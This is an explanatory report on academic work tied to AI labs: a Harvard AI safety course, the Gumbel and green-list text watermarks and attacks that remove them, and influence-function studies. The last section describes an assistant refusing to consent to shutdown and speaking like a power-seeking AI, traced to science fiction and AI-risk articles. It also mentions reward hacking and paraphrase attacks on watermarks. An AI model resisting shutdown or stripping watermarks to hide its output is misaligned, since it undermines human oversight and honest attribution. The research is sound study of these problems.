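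The sharpest criticism was about the content. One student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work is speculative and full of problems. The student wanted more whole-class arguments and more encouragement to challenge the guests. The room was also poorly suited to this, because students sat at group tables and couldn't see one another well. The student also objected that the staff had recorded nearly every meeting and put it on YouTube, calling this "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial". Barak had promised to honor outside speakers' requests not to have their talks recorded. The notice on recording included no such option for students, though it did include a warning that the fixed camera might not capture discussions well.

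Few of the other respondents seem to have felt silenced. Of the 29 who answered a question about expressing their views on controversial topics, 27 agreed that they felt comfortable doing so, and Barak scored above the department's mean for encouraging discussion. However, a student can feel comfortable in a class and still get little chance to argue.

A vote can't settle whether the course was too respectful of the industry, because students who are new to a field can't easily know which objections they haven't heard. The guest list and the reading for the lecture on training give the critic some support. But the assignments required students to test published claims, and in some final projects students found those claims lacking. Students also left with different opinions. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another still thought of AI as a normal technology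 whose harms would be things like scams and job losses.

Most of the written comments were warm, and they often mentioned the guests. One student said Barak had "assembled the avengers of guest speakers". Another felt the course gave a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic disliked something close to what many students valued most, but still recommended the course to anyone who wanted to know how the industry thinks about safety.

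The head teaching assistant considered the criticism fairly mild, but acknowledged a reasonably strong desire for more time to question guests and dispute their claims. The assistant recommended mostly practical changes: starting the final projects earlier, publishing the grading criteria sooner, checking a bit more strictly that students do the reading, and giving credit for the weekly experiments. The assistant didn't recommend recording fewer classes or inviting critics of the labs, and thought that a very similar course could work without famous guests. If so, Barak's contacts made the course more attractive but weren't essential to it.

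The ratings are weak evidence of how ordinary students would receive the course. Everyone in the class had volunteered, spent part of the summer replicating a paper, and passed a selection process that considered interest in the subject. Some were already committed to the subject. Jay Chooi, who co-wrote the class notes for the first week, was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group and had picked the class partly because Barak was an industry expert. Students like these would probably rate any competent course on the subject highly. The department's mean covers courses whose students hadn't been selected this way. Barak's class also had a light workload, at about five and a half hours a week outside class.

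The same caution applies to the answers about careers. Of 32 students who answered, 18 said that the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". Nobody had asked them about their plans beforehand. There was also no comparison with rejected applicants, which would have been informative because they were presumably interested in AI safety too.

### The 2026 edition

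Barak taught the course again in the autumn of 2026 with a different set of speakers, and posted students' notes on the first six lectures on his blog (Barak, 2026). Carlini returned, this time to talk about what AI can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo spoke about AI systems that improve themselves. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left in 2024, spoke about grading models and about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted.

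The change is easiest to see in economics. OpenAI's chief economist was the only guest scheduled for that subject in 2025, while the 2026 speakers were Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. Barak also moved economics from the end of October to October 1, and self-improving AI from the sixth lecture to the fourth.

The course added a guest lecture on open models, which had not had their own on the 2025 schedule. In *Open Language Models*, on October 22, Lambert (2026) asked the class who should control the technology and whether anyone can once it is open. He distinguished open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code so that others can replicate or study the work. OpenAI earns most of its money by selling access to closed models, so this lecture, too, introduced students to ideas outside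 the company's usual point of view.

No public document links these changes to the complaints of 2025. Barak may have wanted new people, or found it easier to attract outsiders once the course had a reputation. The format changed less. Students still wrote up the lectures in small groups, but their notes now appeared on Barak's blog instead of on LessWrong. At least one lecture, on economics, again came with an experiment. Barak also kept recording lectures, a practice his sharpest critic had objected to, and videos of three of the first six went online.

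## Watermarking: a research question that began inside OpenAI

Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI was a method for watermarking text, which hides a statistical signal in a language model's output so that someone with a secret key can later identify its source. He proposed it in 2022, a few months into his leave and before ChatGPT came out. University researchers have since written a great deal about watermarking, and some of their results go well beyond his. But other academics began working on the problem soon after he did, so it is hard to say how much the subject owes to his job.

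He first described the scheme publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He had been looking for projects that OpenAI could deploy, that addressed a real danger and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had worried that nothing would meet all three conditions, but watermarking did. Most of the misuses of a text model he could think of, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda, involved hiding the model's part in the work.

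OpenAI had two options that were more obvious than watermarking. It could store every response and look up suspicious texts later, but the lookup results might reveal what other customers had been writing. It could also train a second model to tell human writing from machine writing. Aaronson told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that such detectors had flagged parts of Shakespeare and the Bible. He also expected them to get worse as language models got better at writing like people.

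### How the model chooses a token

Ordinary software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aaronson changed only this step, replacing the random numbers with pseudorandom ones that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can recompute.

For each candidate token *i*, the software feeds the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then outputs the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave token *i*.

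Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the model is considering three tokens.

| Token | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| bed | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The software writes "bed". "Roof" has a larger r than "sofa", but because "roof" has a low probability, the software raises its r to the tenth power, which makes it tiny. The software picks an unlikely token only if its r is very close to 1.

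The surprising part is that this rule leaves the model's probabilities exactly as they were. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest value of tᵢ = −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that tᵢ is greater than some number t is e^(−pᵢt). One can think of tᵢ as the time a runner takes to finish a race, where runners with a higher p tend to finish sooner. Token *i* wins if it finishes at some time t and all the others take longer, and adding up over every possible t gives

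P(*i* wins) = ∫₀^∞ pᵢe^(−pᵢt) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ e^(−pⱼt) dt = pᵢ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt = pᵢ

The exponents combine into −t because the token probabilities add up to 1. So over many values of r, "sofa" still appears 60% of the time, "bed" 30% and "roof" 10%.

Statisticians knew this way of sampling as the Gumbel-max trick long before language models. The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, which −ln(−ln r) follows when r is uniform. Researchers therefore usually call Aaronson's scheme the Gumbel watermark. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, studied rules that give each token a value based only on its p and r, then pick the token with the highest value. They showed that Aaronson's is essentially the only such rule that preserves the token probabilities and behaves consistently when two tokens merge into one.

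### How the detector finds the signal

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which is large when r is close to 1.

A person writing without the key chooses words independently of r. Each token's r is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and ln(1/(1−r)) has a mean and standard deviation of 1. A human text of T tokens should therefore score about T, give or take √T.

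Watermarked text scores higher because the software favored tokens with a large r. The size of the effect is easiest to see when the model has *k* equally likely options. All the powers are then the same, so the software simply picks the token with the largest r, which is also the one that adds most to the score. The largest of *k* such scores averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, a sum known as the *k*-th harmonic number. Fernandez and colleagues proved the general version. A chosen token of probability p adds, on average, the harmonic number of 1/p, where a formula extends harmonic numbers to fractions:

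H(z) = Σₙ₌₁^∞ (1/n − 1/(n+z)), with z = 1/p

| Probability of the chosen token | Average added to the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 1/4 | 2.08 |
| 1/10 | 2.93 |

A text of 200 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options, should score about 200 without the watermark, with a standard deviation of about 14. With the watermark it should score about 300, which is seven standard deviations higher. A human text of that length would reach 300 by chance less than once in a billion times.

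The first row of the table shows the scheme's basic limitation. If the model is certain of the next token, p is 1 and the software outputs that token whatever its r is. The r is then random, so the token adds 1 on average, as it would in human writing. In Aaronson's example, the model was more than 99% confident that "hill" would follow "The ball rolls down the".

Near-certain tokens are common. Li and colleagues recorded the probability of the most likely token at about 5,000 positions in text from ChatGPT-3.5, and it was above 99% at about 30% of them.

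Predictable text therefore needs to be much longer for the watermark to be detected. If the model had been certain of three in every four tokens in the example, the watermarked text would have scored only about 225, less than two standard deviations above the human average. Getting back to seven standard deviations would take 3,200 tokens. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows as (1/δ²)·log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are) and α is the acceptable chance of error.

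Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect the watermark. The prototype computed each r from a run of five tokens. A longer run makes the watermark harder to notice, but it also means that changing one word spoils more runs. Deleting a few words or moving a paragraph leaves most runs intact, but translating the text or having another model paraphrase it does not. Aaronson said from the beginning that he didn't know how to defend against either.

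### A separate scheme from Maryland

In January 2023, about two months after Aaronson's lecture, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, all at the University of Maryland, published a complete scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. The scheme uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The bonus makes green tokens more likely to be chosen when there are many good options, but it makes little difference when one token already has nearly all the probability.

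The detector counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the tokens in a human text should be green too, and the detector computes z = 2(G − T/2)/√T. The group flagged any text with z above 4, a threshold that should wrongly flag human text about three times in 100,000. In tests on 200-token passages from a small Meta model, the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as ones the model had memorized, so the Maryland scheme has the same weakness as Aaronson's.

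Unlike Aaronson's scheme, the green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the output slightly worse. Fernandez and colleagues tested watermarked Llama models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The smallest model's average score was 20.5 without a watermark, 20.4 or 20.5 with Aaronson's and 19.1 with the green list. The gap was smaller for larger models.

The Maryland group knew about Aaronson's project. They cited his lecture, said that the details weren't yet available and hoped to compare the two methods later. They couldn't have copied his formula from the lecture, where he spelled out only the case of equally likely tokens. He gave the full rule to Filan in 2023. Their funders included US military research programs, the National Science Foundation, Amazon and Open Philanthropy, but not OpenAI. The scheme was their own, though the lecture may have encouraged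 them to start, or to finish quickly.

### Watermarks that nobody can notice

Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities right for a single response, but the same run of tokens always produces the same values of r. Someone who enters the same prompt twice will therefore get the same answer twice, which usually wouldn't happen with an ordinary model. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, though this would weaken the signal. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, lists a later variant called GumbelSoft, which is designed to produce more varied output.

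Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) turned this weakness into a precise question in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send both models as many prompts as its running time allows and base each one on the earlier answers. They proved that such watermarks exist for any language model if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

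In their construction, the model begins each response with truly random choices and keeps track of how much randomness it has used. Once it has used enough that no two responses are likely to begin the same way, the opening words become part of the input to the pseudorandom function, and the watermark begins. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible place. It will almost certainly find the watermark in a response of length L if the response contains more than roughly λ√L bits of unpredictability, where λ sets the level of security. They also showed that some such requirement is unavoidable, because a predictable response leaves no room for a hidden signal.

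The drawback is that the rest of the watermark depends on the exact opening, so changing one word there can destroy it, whereas Aaronson's scheme would lose only a few runs. Christ and Gunn worked on codes that tolerate random errors, and Golowich and Moitra (June 2024) set out to make undetectable watermarks survive an adversary who inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text.

Sam Gunn, whom Aaronson proudly mentions as a former student, had been an undergraduate at Austin and was by then a doctoral student at Berkeley with a Google fellowship. Miranda Christ was at Columbia and Or Zamir at Princeton. The three knew of Aaronson's project from his blog, and they wrote "it appears" when describing its guarantee, which suggests that they had no inside account of it. Gunn's connection with Aaronson came from the university and would presumably have existed even if Aaronson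 had never worked for OpenAI.

### How well watermarks hold up

The early papers on text watermarks had checked for false alarms, where human text is flagged as watermarked, on only about 500 human texts. Fernandez and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, the company Imatag and Meta, ran a million tests on Wikipedia passages and found many more false alarms than the usual statistics predicted. The main cause was repetition, because the same few tokens kept producing the same pseudorandom result and the test counted it each time. One passage contained a long run of line breaks, and the green-list test put the chance of such a result in human text at 10⁻²¹. When the researchers switched to exact statistical formulas and counted each repeated run only once, the error rates came close to the predicted ones.

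They also tried a strict version of the test on about 10,000 chatbot responses, allowing one false accusation in 100,000. Aaronson's scheme, using the four preceding tokens, caught 71% of the watermarked responses at the model's normal level of randomness. After they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, it caught only 6%. The green list, at a comparable strength, fell from 76% to 3% after the same replacement. Replacing 30% of the tokens is heavy editing, but these results are much less impressive than the example with 200 coin flips because real text has many predictable tokens.

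Li and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Northwestern, found that Aaronson's formula was also less powerful at detection than it could have been. They worked out the best possible way to score the values of r when the only thing known about the model is an upper limit on the probability it gives any token. His formula performed worse than theirs at every limit they studied, but it beat the other existing formulas when the limit was high, which is the more realistic case.

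Barak co-wrote the most discouraging theoretical result, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), with Hanlin Zhang and others. They proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be strong, meaning impossible for an attacker with limited computing power to remove without making the text noticeably worse. One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt. The other is that small changes often keep a response good, and that enough of them can lead to almost any other good response. The theorem applies even if the key and the detection method are secret.

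How much this matters depends on who is trying to remove the watermark. A government running a propaganda campaign can probably put in the effort. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that most students who cheat are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work". The theorem doesn't rule out a watermark that catches them. The second assumption is also weaker for requests for a particular fact, which may have only a few good answers, than for essay questions, which have a huge number.

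Aaronson calls Barak an old friend, and both were complexity theorists long before they worked on AI. It isn't clear whether Barak had started at OpenAI when the paper came out in November 2023.

### Open questions and newer work

In the interview with Filan, Aaronson named two problems he couldn't solve. He wanted a watermark that anyone could check with a public key but only the owner of a private key could insert. Outsiders could then check a company's claim about whether its model had written a text. For models that anyone can download, he also wanted a watermark in the weights that users couldn't remove without more or less retraining the model.

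Academics took up both. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) worked on the first in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. They cited a talk Aaronson gave that summer at Crypto, a major cryptography conference, and thanked Christ for her suggestions. Christ, Gunn, Malkin and colleagues (2024) worked on the second in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They put a watermark into a model's weights and proved that, under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows, removing it would damage the model. They cited Aaronson's 2022 lecture. Christ did this work as a student researcher at Google.

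His third question was whether a watermark could be in a text's meaning instead of its wording, so that it would survive translation and paraphrase. In 2023, Abe Hou and colleagues partly answered it with a method called SemStamp. A neural network maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby points in a space, which is divided into allowed and forbidden regions. The language model generates candidate sentences until one lands in an allowed region. A paraphrase usually stays close to the original, so it often keeps the signal. But the method needs extra computing for every sentence and, unlike Aaronson's, doesn't guarantee that the output is unchanged. At the end of 2025, Aaronson still considered the problem open, including how to define it. Barak's theorem also covers watermarks in meaning, so it limits what any solution can achieve.

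Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is more technical. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) derives the best detector for the Gumbel watermark when there are repeated runs. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, built a new family of schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, because an earlier scheme of this kind gave too little variety and was slow to check. They tested a practical version on models from Meta and Mistral, and also built a theoretical version that is undetectable in the sense of Christ and colleagues. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026), which continues the Maryland line of work, predicts how often a watermarked model will choose green tokens. This should help developers set the watermark's strength by calculation instead of trial and error.

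Papers on other topics have also used Aaronson's detector. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) is about speeding up language models by having a small model draft tokens that a large one accepts or rejects. It uses his score to check whether a watermark survives this process. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) is a statistics paper about monitoring data as it arrives, and watermarked text is one of its test cases.

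### Watermarks in the classroom

Watermarking is regularly taught. A tutorial at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, presented the green list and the Gumbel watermark as the two representative schemes. The UC San Diego safety course covered watermarking in several lectures in autumn 2025. One student presented the paper Barak co-wrote, according to UC San Diego's *Lecture15 watermarking part2*.

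The course also had students implement the Gumbel watermark for DNA sequences. UC San Diego's *Lecture16 watermarking part3* reports that about half the groups got it right. The common mistake was to use the model's probabilities in the detector, although Aaronson's score can be computed without them. The lecturer showed one wrong answer as a "possibly hallucinated" version of the scheme, apparently suspecting that an AI had written it.

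Aaronson has often explained the scheme himself. He covered it in the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's spring 2023 public lecture, while he was still on leave from the university. In *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (2024), a webinar for mathematical physicists, he presented watermarking as a problem that theorists could help with. He was also an invited speaker at a workshop on watermarking at ICLR, a large machine learning conference (Aaronson, 2025). Researchers who refer to the scheme still usually cite his 2022 lecture or slides he made with Kirchner. These sources exist because OpenAI let him speak freely about safety work, though not about the abilities of its newest models.

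### What the companies did with it

OpenAI never put the scheme into ChatGPT. When the Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, Aaronson planned to spend his last months at the company pushing for deployment, encouraged by new interest from legislators in the United States and Europe. He later said OpenAI was worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor.

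The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival didn't. OpenAI said publicly that it was also concerned about people who rely on the model to write in a second language. Both worries are reasonable, but the first is a problem of competition more than of technology. A company that watermarks alone risks losing users to its rivals, and a student who wants to cheat can still use another model.

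There was also disagreement about who should have the detector. Aaronson told Axios that the simplest option would be a website where anyone could paste in text. OpenAI was wary of this from the start because people trying to evade detection could use the site too. Publishing the key would also let someone put OpenAI's watermark on text its models had never written.

Google did deploy a text watermark, SynthID, in its Gemini models, using a method that Aaronson calls "extremely similar" to his. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in October 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which secret pseudorandom scores decide each match. The researchers compared user ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no meaningful difference. This is the best available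 evidence that watermarking needn't make a product worse, though the users weren't choosing between a watermarked chatbot and an unmarked one.

Google also released the code, but checking text from Gemini requires Google's own keys. In December 2025 Aaronson complained that people had to apply to use the detector and that Google had been "stingy" with access. Colleagues kept asking him how to tell whether their students had used AI, but even the deployed system was of little use to them.

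The European Union's AI Act may change the companies' incentives. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty began to apply in August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market. The Act doesn't require a particular method. But copied and pasted text can't carry the kind of label that a company can attach to an image file, so a signal in the words themselves is one of the few options. It isn't clear whether the new duty has changed OpenAI's position on watermarking text.

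Other rules require less. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and the legislature moved its start date to August 2026. China has required both visible labels and hidden labels in file data since September 2025. President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for work on watermarking standards, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### How much of this came from the job

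The Gumbel watermark probably would not have existed in 2022 without OpenAI. Aaronson had spent two decades on quantum computing and had kept his distance from AI safety, but now he was looking for a problem that would be useful to his new employer. His position also gave him an engineer to build a prototype.

The mathematics, however, did not depend on anything inside the company. The proof uses only a list of probabilities and some random numbers, so a university theorist could have written it. The sampling trick was already well known, and many people started working on the problem in 2023. If Aaronson had stayed in Austin, someone else would likely have applied the trick to language models within a year or so.

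The wider field would almost certainly exist without Aaronson. Computer scientists were hiding marks in text by 2001, though they did it by swapping synonyms or rearranging sentences. ChatGPT then gave universities a practical reason to care about watermarking. The Maryland team published its scheme less than two months after ChatGPT's release, without access to Aaronson's formula, and a large share of later work builds on that scheme.

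Aaronson's influence is easier to see in the theoretical research on watermarking. Christ, Gunn and Zamir compared their guarantee with his, and other researchers worked on problems he had described in public. Some of them might have chosen those problems anyway, since a cryptographer would ask first about public keys and resistance to tampering. He has also kept watermarking among the research problems of his new group at Austin. But most of his contributions to other people's research reached them through a blog, a podcast and conference talks, so they didn't need a returning professor on their own campus. OpenAI could have run a trial on ChatGPT's users, which no university could do, but it was Google that ran and published such a trial.

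## Influence functions: a university method enlarged at Anthropic and taken back to Toronto

Grosse brought his subject to Anthropic, whereas Aaronson took up watermarking after he joined OpenAI. Grosse and his students at Toronto had already worked on the mathematics behind influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. At Anthropic they applied the method to far larger models than anyone had before, and the Toronto group then kept improving it.

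Influence functions are most useful when a model does something unexpected. Suppose a chatbot asks its user not to switch it off. It may be repeating a passage from a novel or imitating a type of character common in its training data. Or it may have worked out that it can't achieve anything once it is off, which would worry a developer much more. The request alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the training texts that influenced it might. Grosse wants to find those texts efficiently so that researchers can then investigate the detailed mechanism.

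An influence function uses the finished model to estimate whether a behavior would disappear if a suspect text were deleted from the training data. The most direct test would be to delete the text and train the model again, but training a large model costs millions of dollars, and there are many millions of texts to test.

### The formula, tried on three numbers

Suppose an example z had received a little extra weight, ε, during training. Some quantity f that depends on the model would then have changed by about ε times

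−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The simplest case is a "model" with a single number, θ, which should be as close as possible to the data 1, 2 and 3. If the loss, or penalty for error, is half the squared distance from each example, training ends at the mean, 2. The table gives the value of each symbol when z is the example 3.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights after training | 2 |
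| f(θ) | The quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer | θ itself |
| ∇f(θ) | The gradient of f: how fast f changes as each weight changes | 1 |
| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is one number | No effect |
| L(z, θ) | The loss on example z | ½(3 − θ)² |
| ∇L(z, θ) | How fast that loss changes as each weight changes | θ − 3 = −1 |
| H | The Hessian: how sharply the average loss over all the data curves | 1 |
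| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H | 1 |

The influence is −1 × 1 × (−1) = 1. Each example has a weight of 1/3 in the average loss, so removing the 3 means setting ε to −1/3. The formula therefore predicts that the mean will fall from 2 to about 1.67, but it actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

The prediction is wrong because the exact answer, (2 + 3ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve, and the formula approximates it with the straight line that touches it at ε = 0. The approximation gets worse as ε moves away from 0, and removing a third of the data moves it far. If there were 100 copies of each number, removing a single 3 would change the mean to 1.996656, and the formula would predict 1.996667. A language model learns from so many texts that this kind of error should be small for any one of them, but other kinds of error are not small.

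Each term in the formula has the same role in a network with billions of weights. ∇L gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights, H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance from all the other examples, and ∇f converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in behavior.

The method comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described it in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a simple model that recognized handwritten digits, they predicted the effect of removing training examples, and their predictions closely matched the results of retraining without them. They also found that some correctly labeled examples made the model's predictions worse. For instance, one image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize another 7.

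### Inverting a matrix too large to store

H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest Grosse later studied at Anthropic, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer could store it, and inverting it would be even harder, since the work grows with the cube of the number of weights.

Koh and Liang avoided writing H down by using LiSSA, a procedure that approaches the answer through repeated small corrections. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new question about the model.

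A faster way came from Toronto research on speeding up the training of neural networks. Grosse was a postdoctoral researcher there from 2014 to 2016, according to *On the origin of rogue AI*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement of a talk he gave. During that time, *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) presented K-FAC, a method that approximates the curvature of the loss with little computation. Training can use this curvature to take longer steps where the loss is flat and shorter ones where it is steep.

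K-FAC first ignores interactions between layers of the network, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input from the layer below and an error signal passed back from the layer above. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. The block then becomes a Kronecker product of two small matrices, A ⊗ S, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. A describes how the inputs vary together, and S describes how the error signals vary together.

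This is useful because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the small matrices need inverting. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

Three years later, *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced a correction called EK-FAC, also to speed up training. The two small matrices determine the main directions of curvature and the amount of curvature in each. If the independence assumption is wrong, the amounts will be wrong. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the amounts from the gradients, which takes only one extra number per weight.

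Anthropic was founded in 2021, so neither method can have come from there.

### What the estimates really measure

In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the formula's estimates for neural networks often failed to predict the results of retraining, and called them "fragile". Grosse's group investigated why. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch to five causes and found that three accounted for most of it.

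Influence function estimates differ from the results of retraining without an example for three main reasons. First, retraining starts from fresh random weights, and a network can end up at a quite different solution that fits the data equally well. The formula covers only small movements away from the existing solution. Second, researchers add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature so that they can invert the matrix, and this also holds the weights near their old values. Third, engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of more training, which has nothing to do with the missing example. The straight-line error and the error in approximating H⁻¹ were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks.

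Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula instead estimates how the trained model would change if it had to adjust to the removal of an example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. They called this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and found that influence estimates matched it well.

That is a good defense of the method for tasks like finding mislabeled data. The defense is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a model trained without certain texts would still resist being switched off, because that question is about retraining.

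"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" came out in September 2022, eleven months before Grosse's study with Anthropic, and lists his affiliations as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research center in the city. It is the best evidence that the research program existed at the university first, because it studied influence functions themselves and not just curvature.

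### The 2023 study at Anthropic

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The largest network it had been used on before was an image-processing network with 300 million weights. The three main authors, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, all had Toronto affiliations, and the paper had 14 other authors.

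Each query in the study consisted of a prompt and a completion, and f was the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Some queries stated plain facts, such as who the first US president was. Others contained odd or interesting answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, including one in which it refused to consent to being shut down. The candidates were 512-token passages from the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

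EK-FAC approximated H, but the formula also requires the gradient ∇L for every candidate passage. Computing that for the whole training set would have taken about as much computation as pretraining the model, and the researchers would have had to repeat it for each query. They tried two ways to reduce the work. One was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this would miss any passage that was influential because of its theme and not its wording. The other was to compress the numbers for dozens of queries to fit in memory together, then compute each candidate's gradient once and use it for all of them. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning five million passages would find as many highly influential ones as the word search did, and they scanned at least ten million.

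The clearest finding was that larger models drew on passages with more abstract connections to the query. For the shutdown query, the top passages for the smallest model shared words with it, like "continue" and "existing", but were about subjects such as bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top two were a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A word problem about selling hair clips showed the same change. Influential passages for the smallest model included a legal dispute over the clips that secured an elevator, while those for the largest included a calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

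Influence across languages was also stronger in the larger models. When the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's response, but their influence grew with each increase in model size.

The influence of any one passage was usually small. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the passage multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7, and even values above 0.1 were rare. The researchers found no clear case of the model copying from a particular text, except when it recited famous quotations. *When AI art has no author*, a 2026 WebWire press release about research at MIT, describes something similar in image generators. If the model was trained on a large dataset, it may often be impossible to say whose work went into a picture.

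Word order had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much training on different sentences would help a model complete it. Reworded versions helped considerably if Pfaff's name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the part about the presidency made no further difference. The model was apparently learning from these sentences only that the name exists. Grosse and colleagues suggested that a network's lower layers represent the words it has already processed and its upper layers form its predictions, so an update to one set of layers doesn't carry over to the other.

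They warned that real training might overcome this in ways the formula can't capture. But the following month, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts in one order and reported that the models usually couldn't recall them in the other, which supports the finding with evidence from actual training.

For the shutdown query, most of the influential passages for the largest model were science fiction about lifelike machines. For two other queries, where the assistant talked like a power-seeking AI, they were nearly all articles about the dangers of AI. These results fit the idea that the model was imitating what it had read. According to the study, they are only weak evidence against real planning, because a model could have learned to plan from so many examples that none stood out.

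The study had other limits. It covered pretrained models smaller than the assistant whose answers it analyzed, and it left out fine-tuning. It considered only one type of layer and searched only part of the training data. Grosse and colleagues showed that EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was much faster, but the largest model in that test had 810 million weights. They didn't compare any of their estimates with the results of retraining.

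### Following a model through its training

Back at Toronto, the group worked on one of these gaps. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) sought a method that could handle several stages of training, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The standard formula treats the final weights as the best possible for all the data together, so it doesn't account for when in training the model saw an example.

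Unrolled differentiation avoids this by going back through training step by step to calculate how a change at one step would have altered everything after it. It requires the weights from every step, which is far too much to store for a large model. The new method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature behave roughly the same way throughout each one. The group needed only six saved copies of the model, and used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature in each segment.

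They also tested SOURCE against retraining. For each test, they trained several models on each of 100 random subsets of the training data and recorded how the models did on a query. The score is the correlation between the subsets' true ranking and the ranking the method predicted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. SOURCE beat earlier methods, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. But each test requires at least hundreds of training runs, so researchers can't do it with a model of the size Anthropic used.

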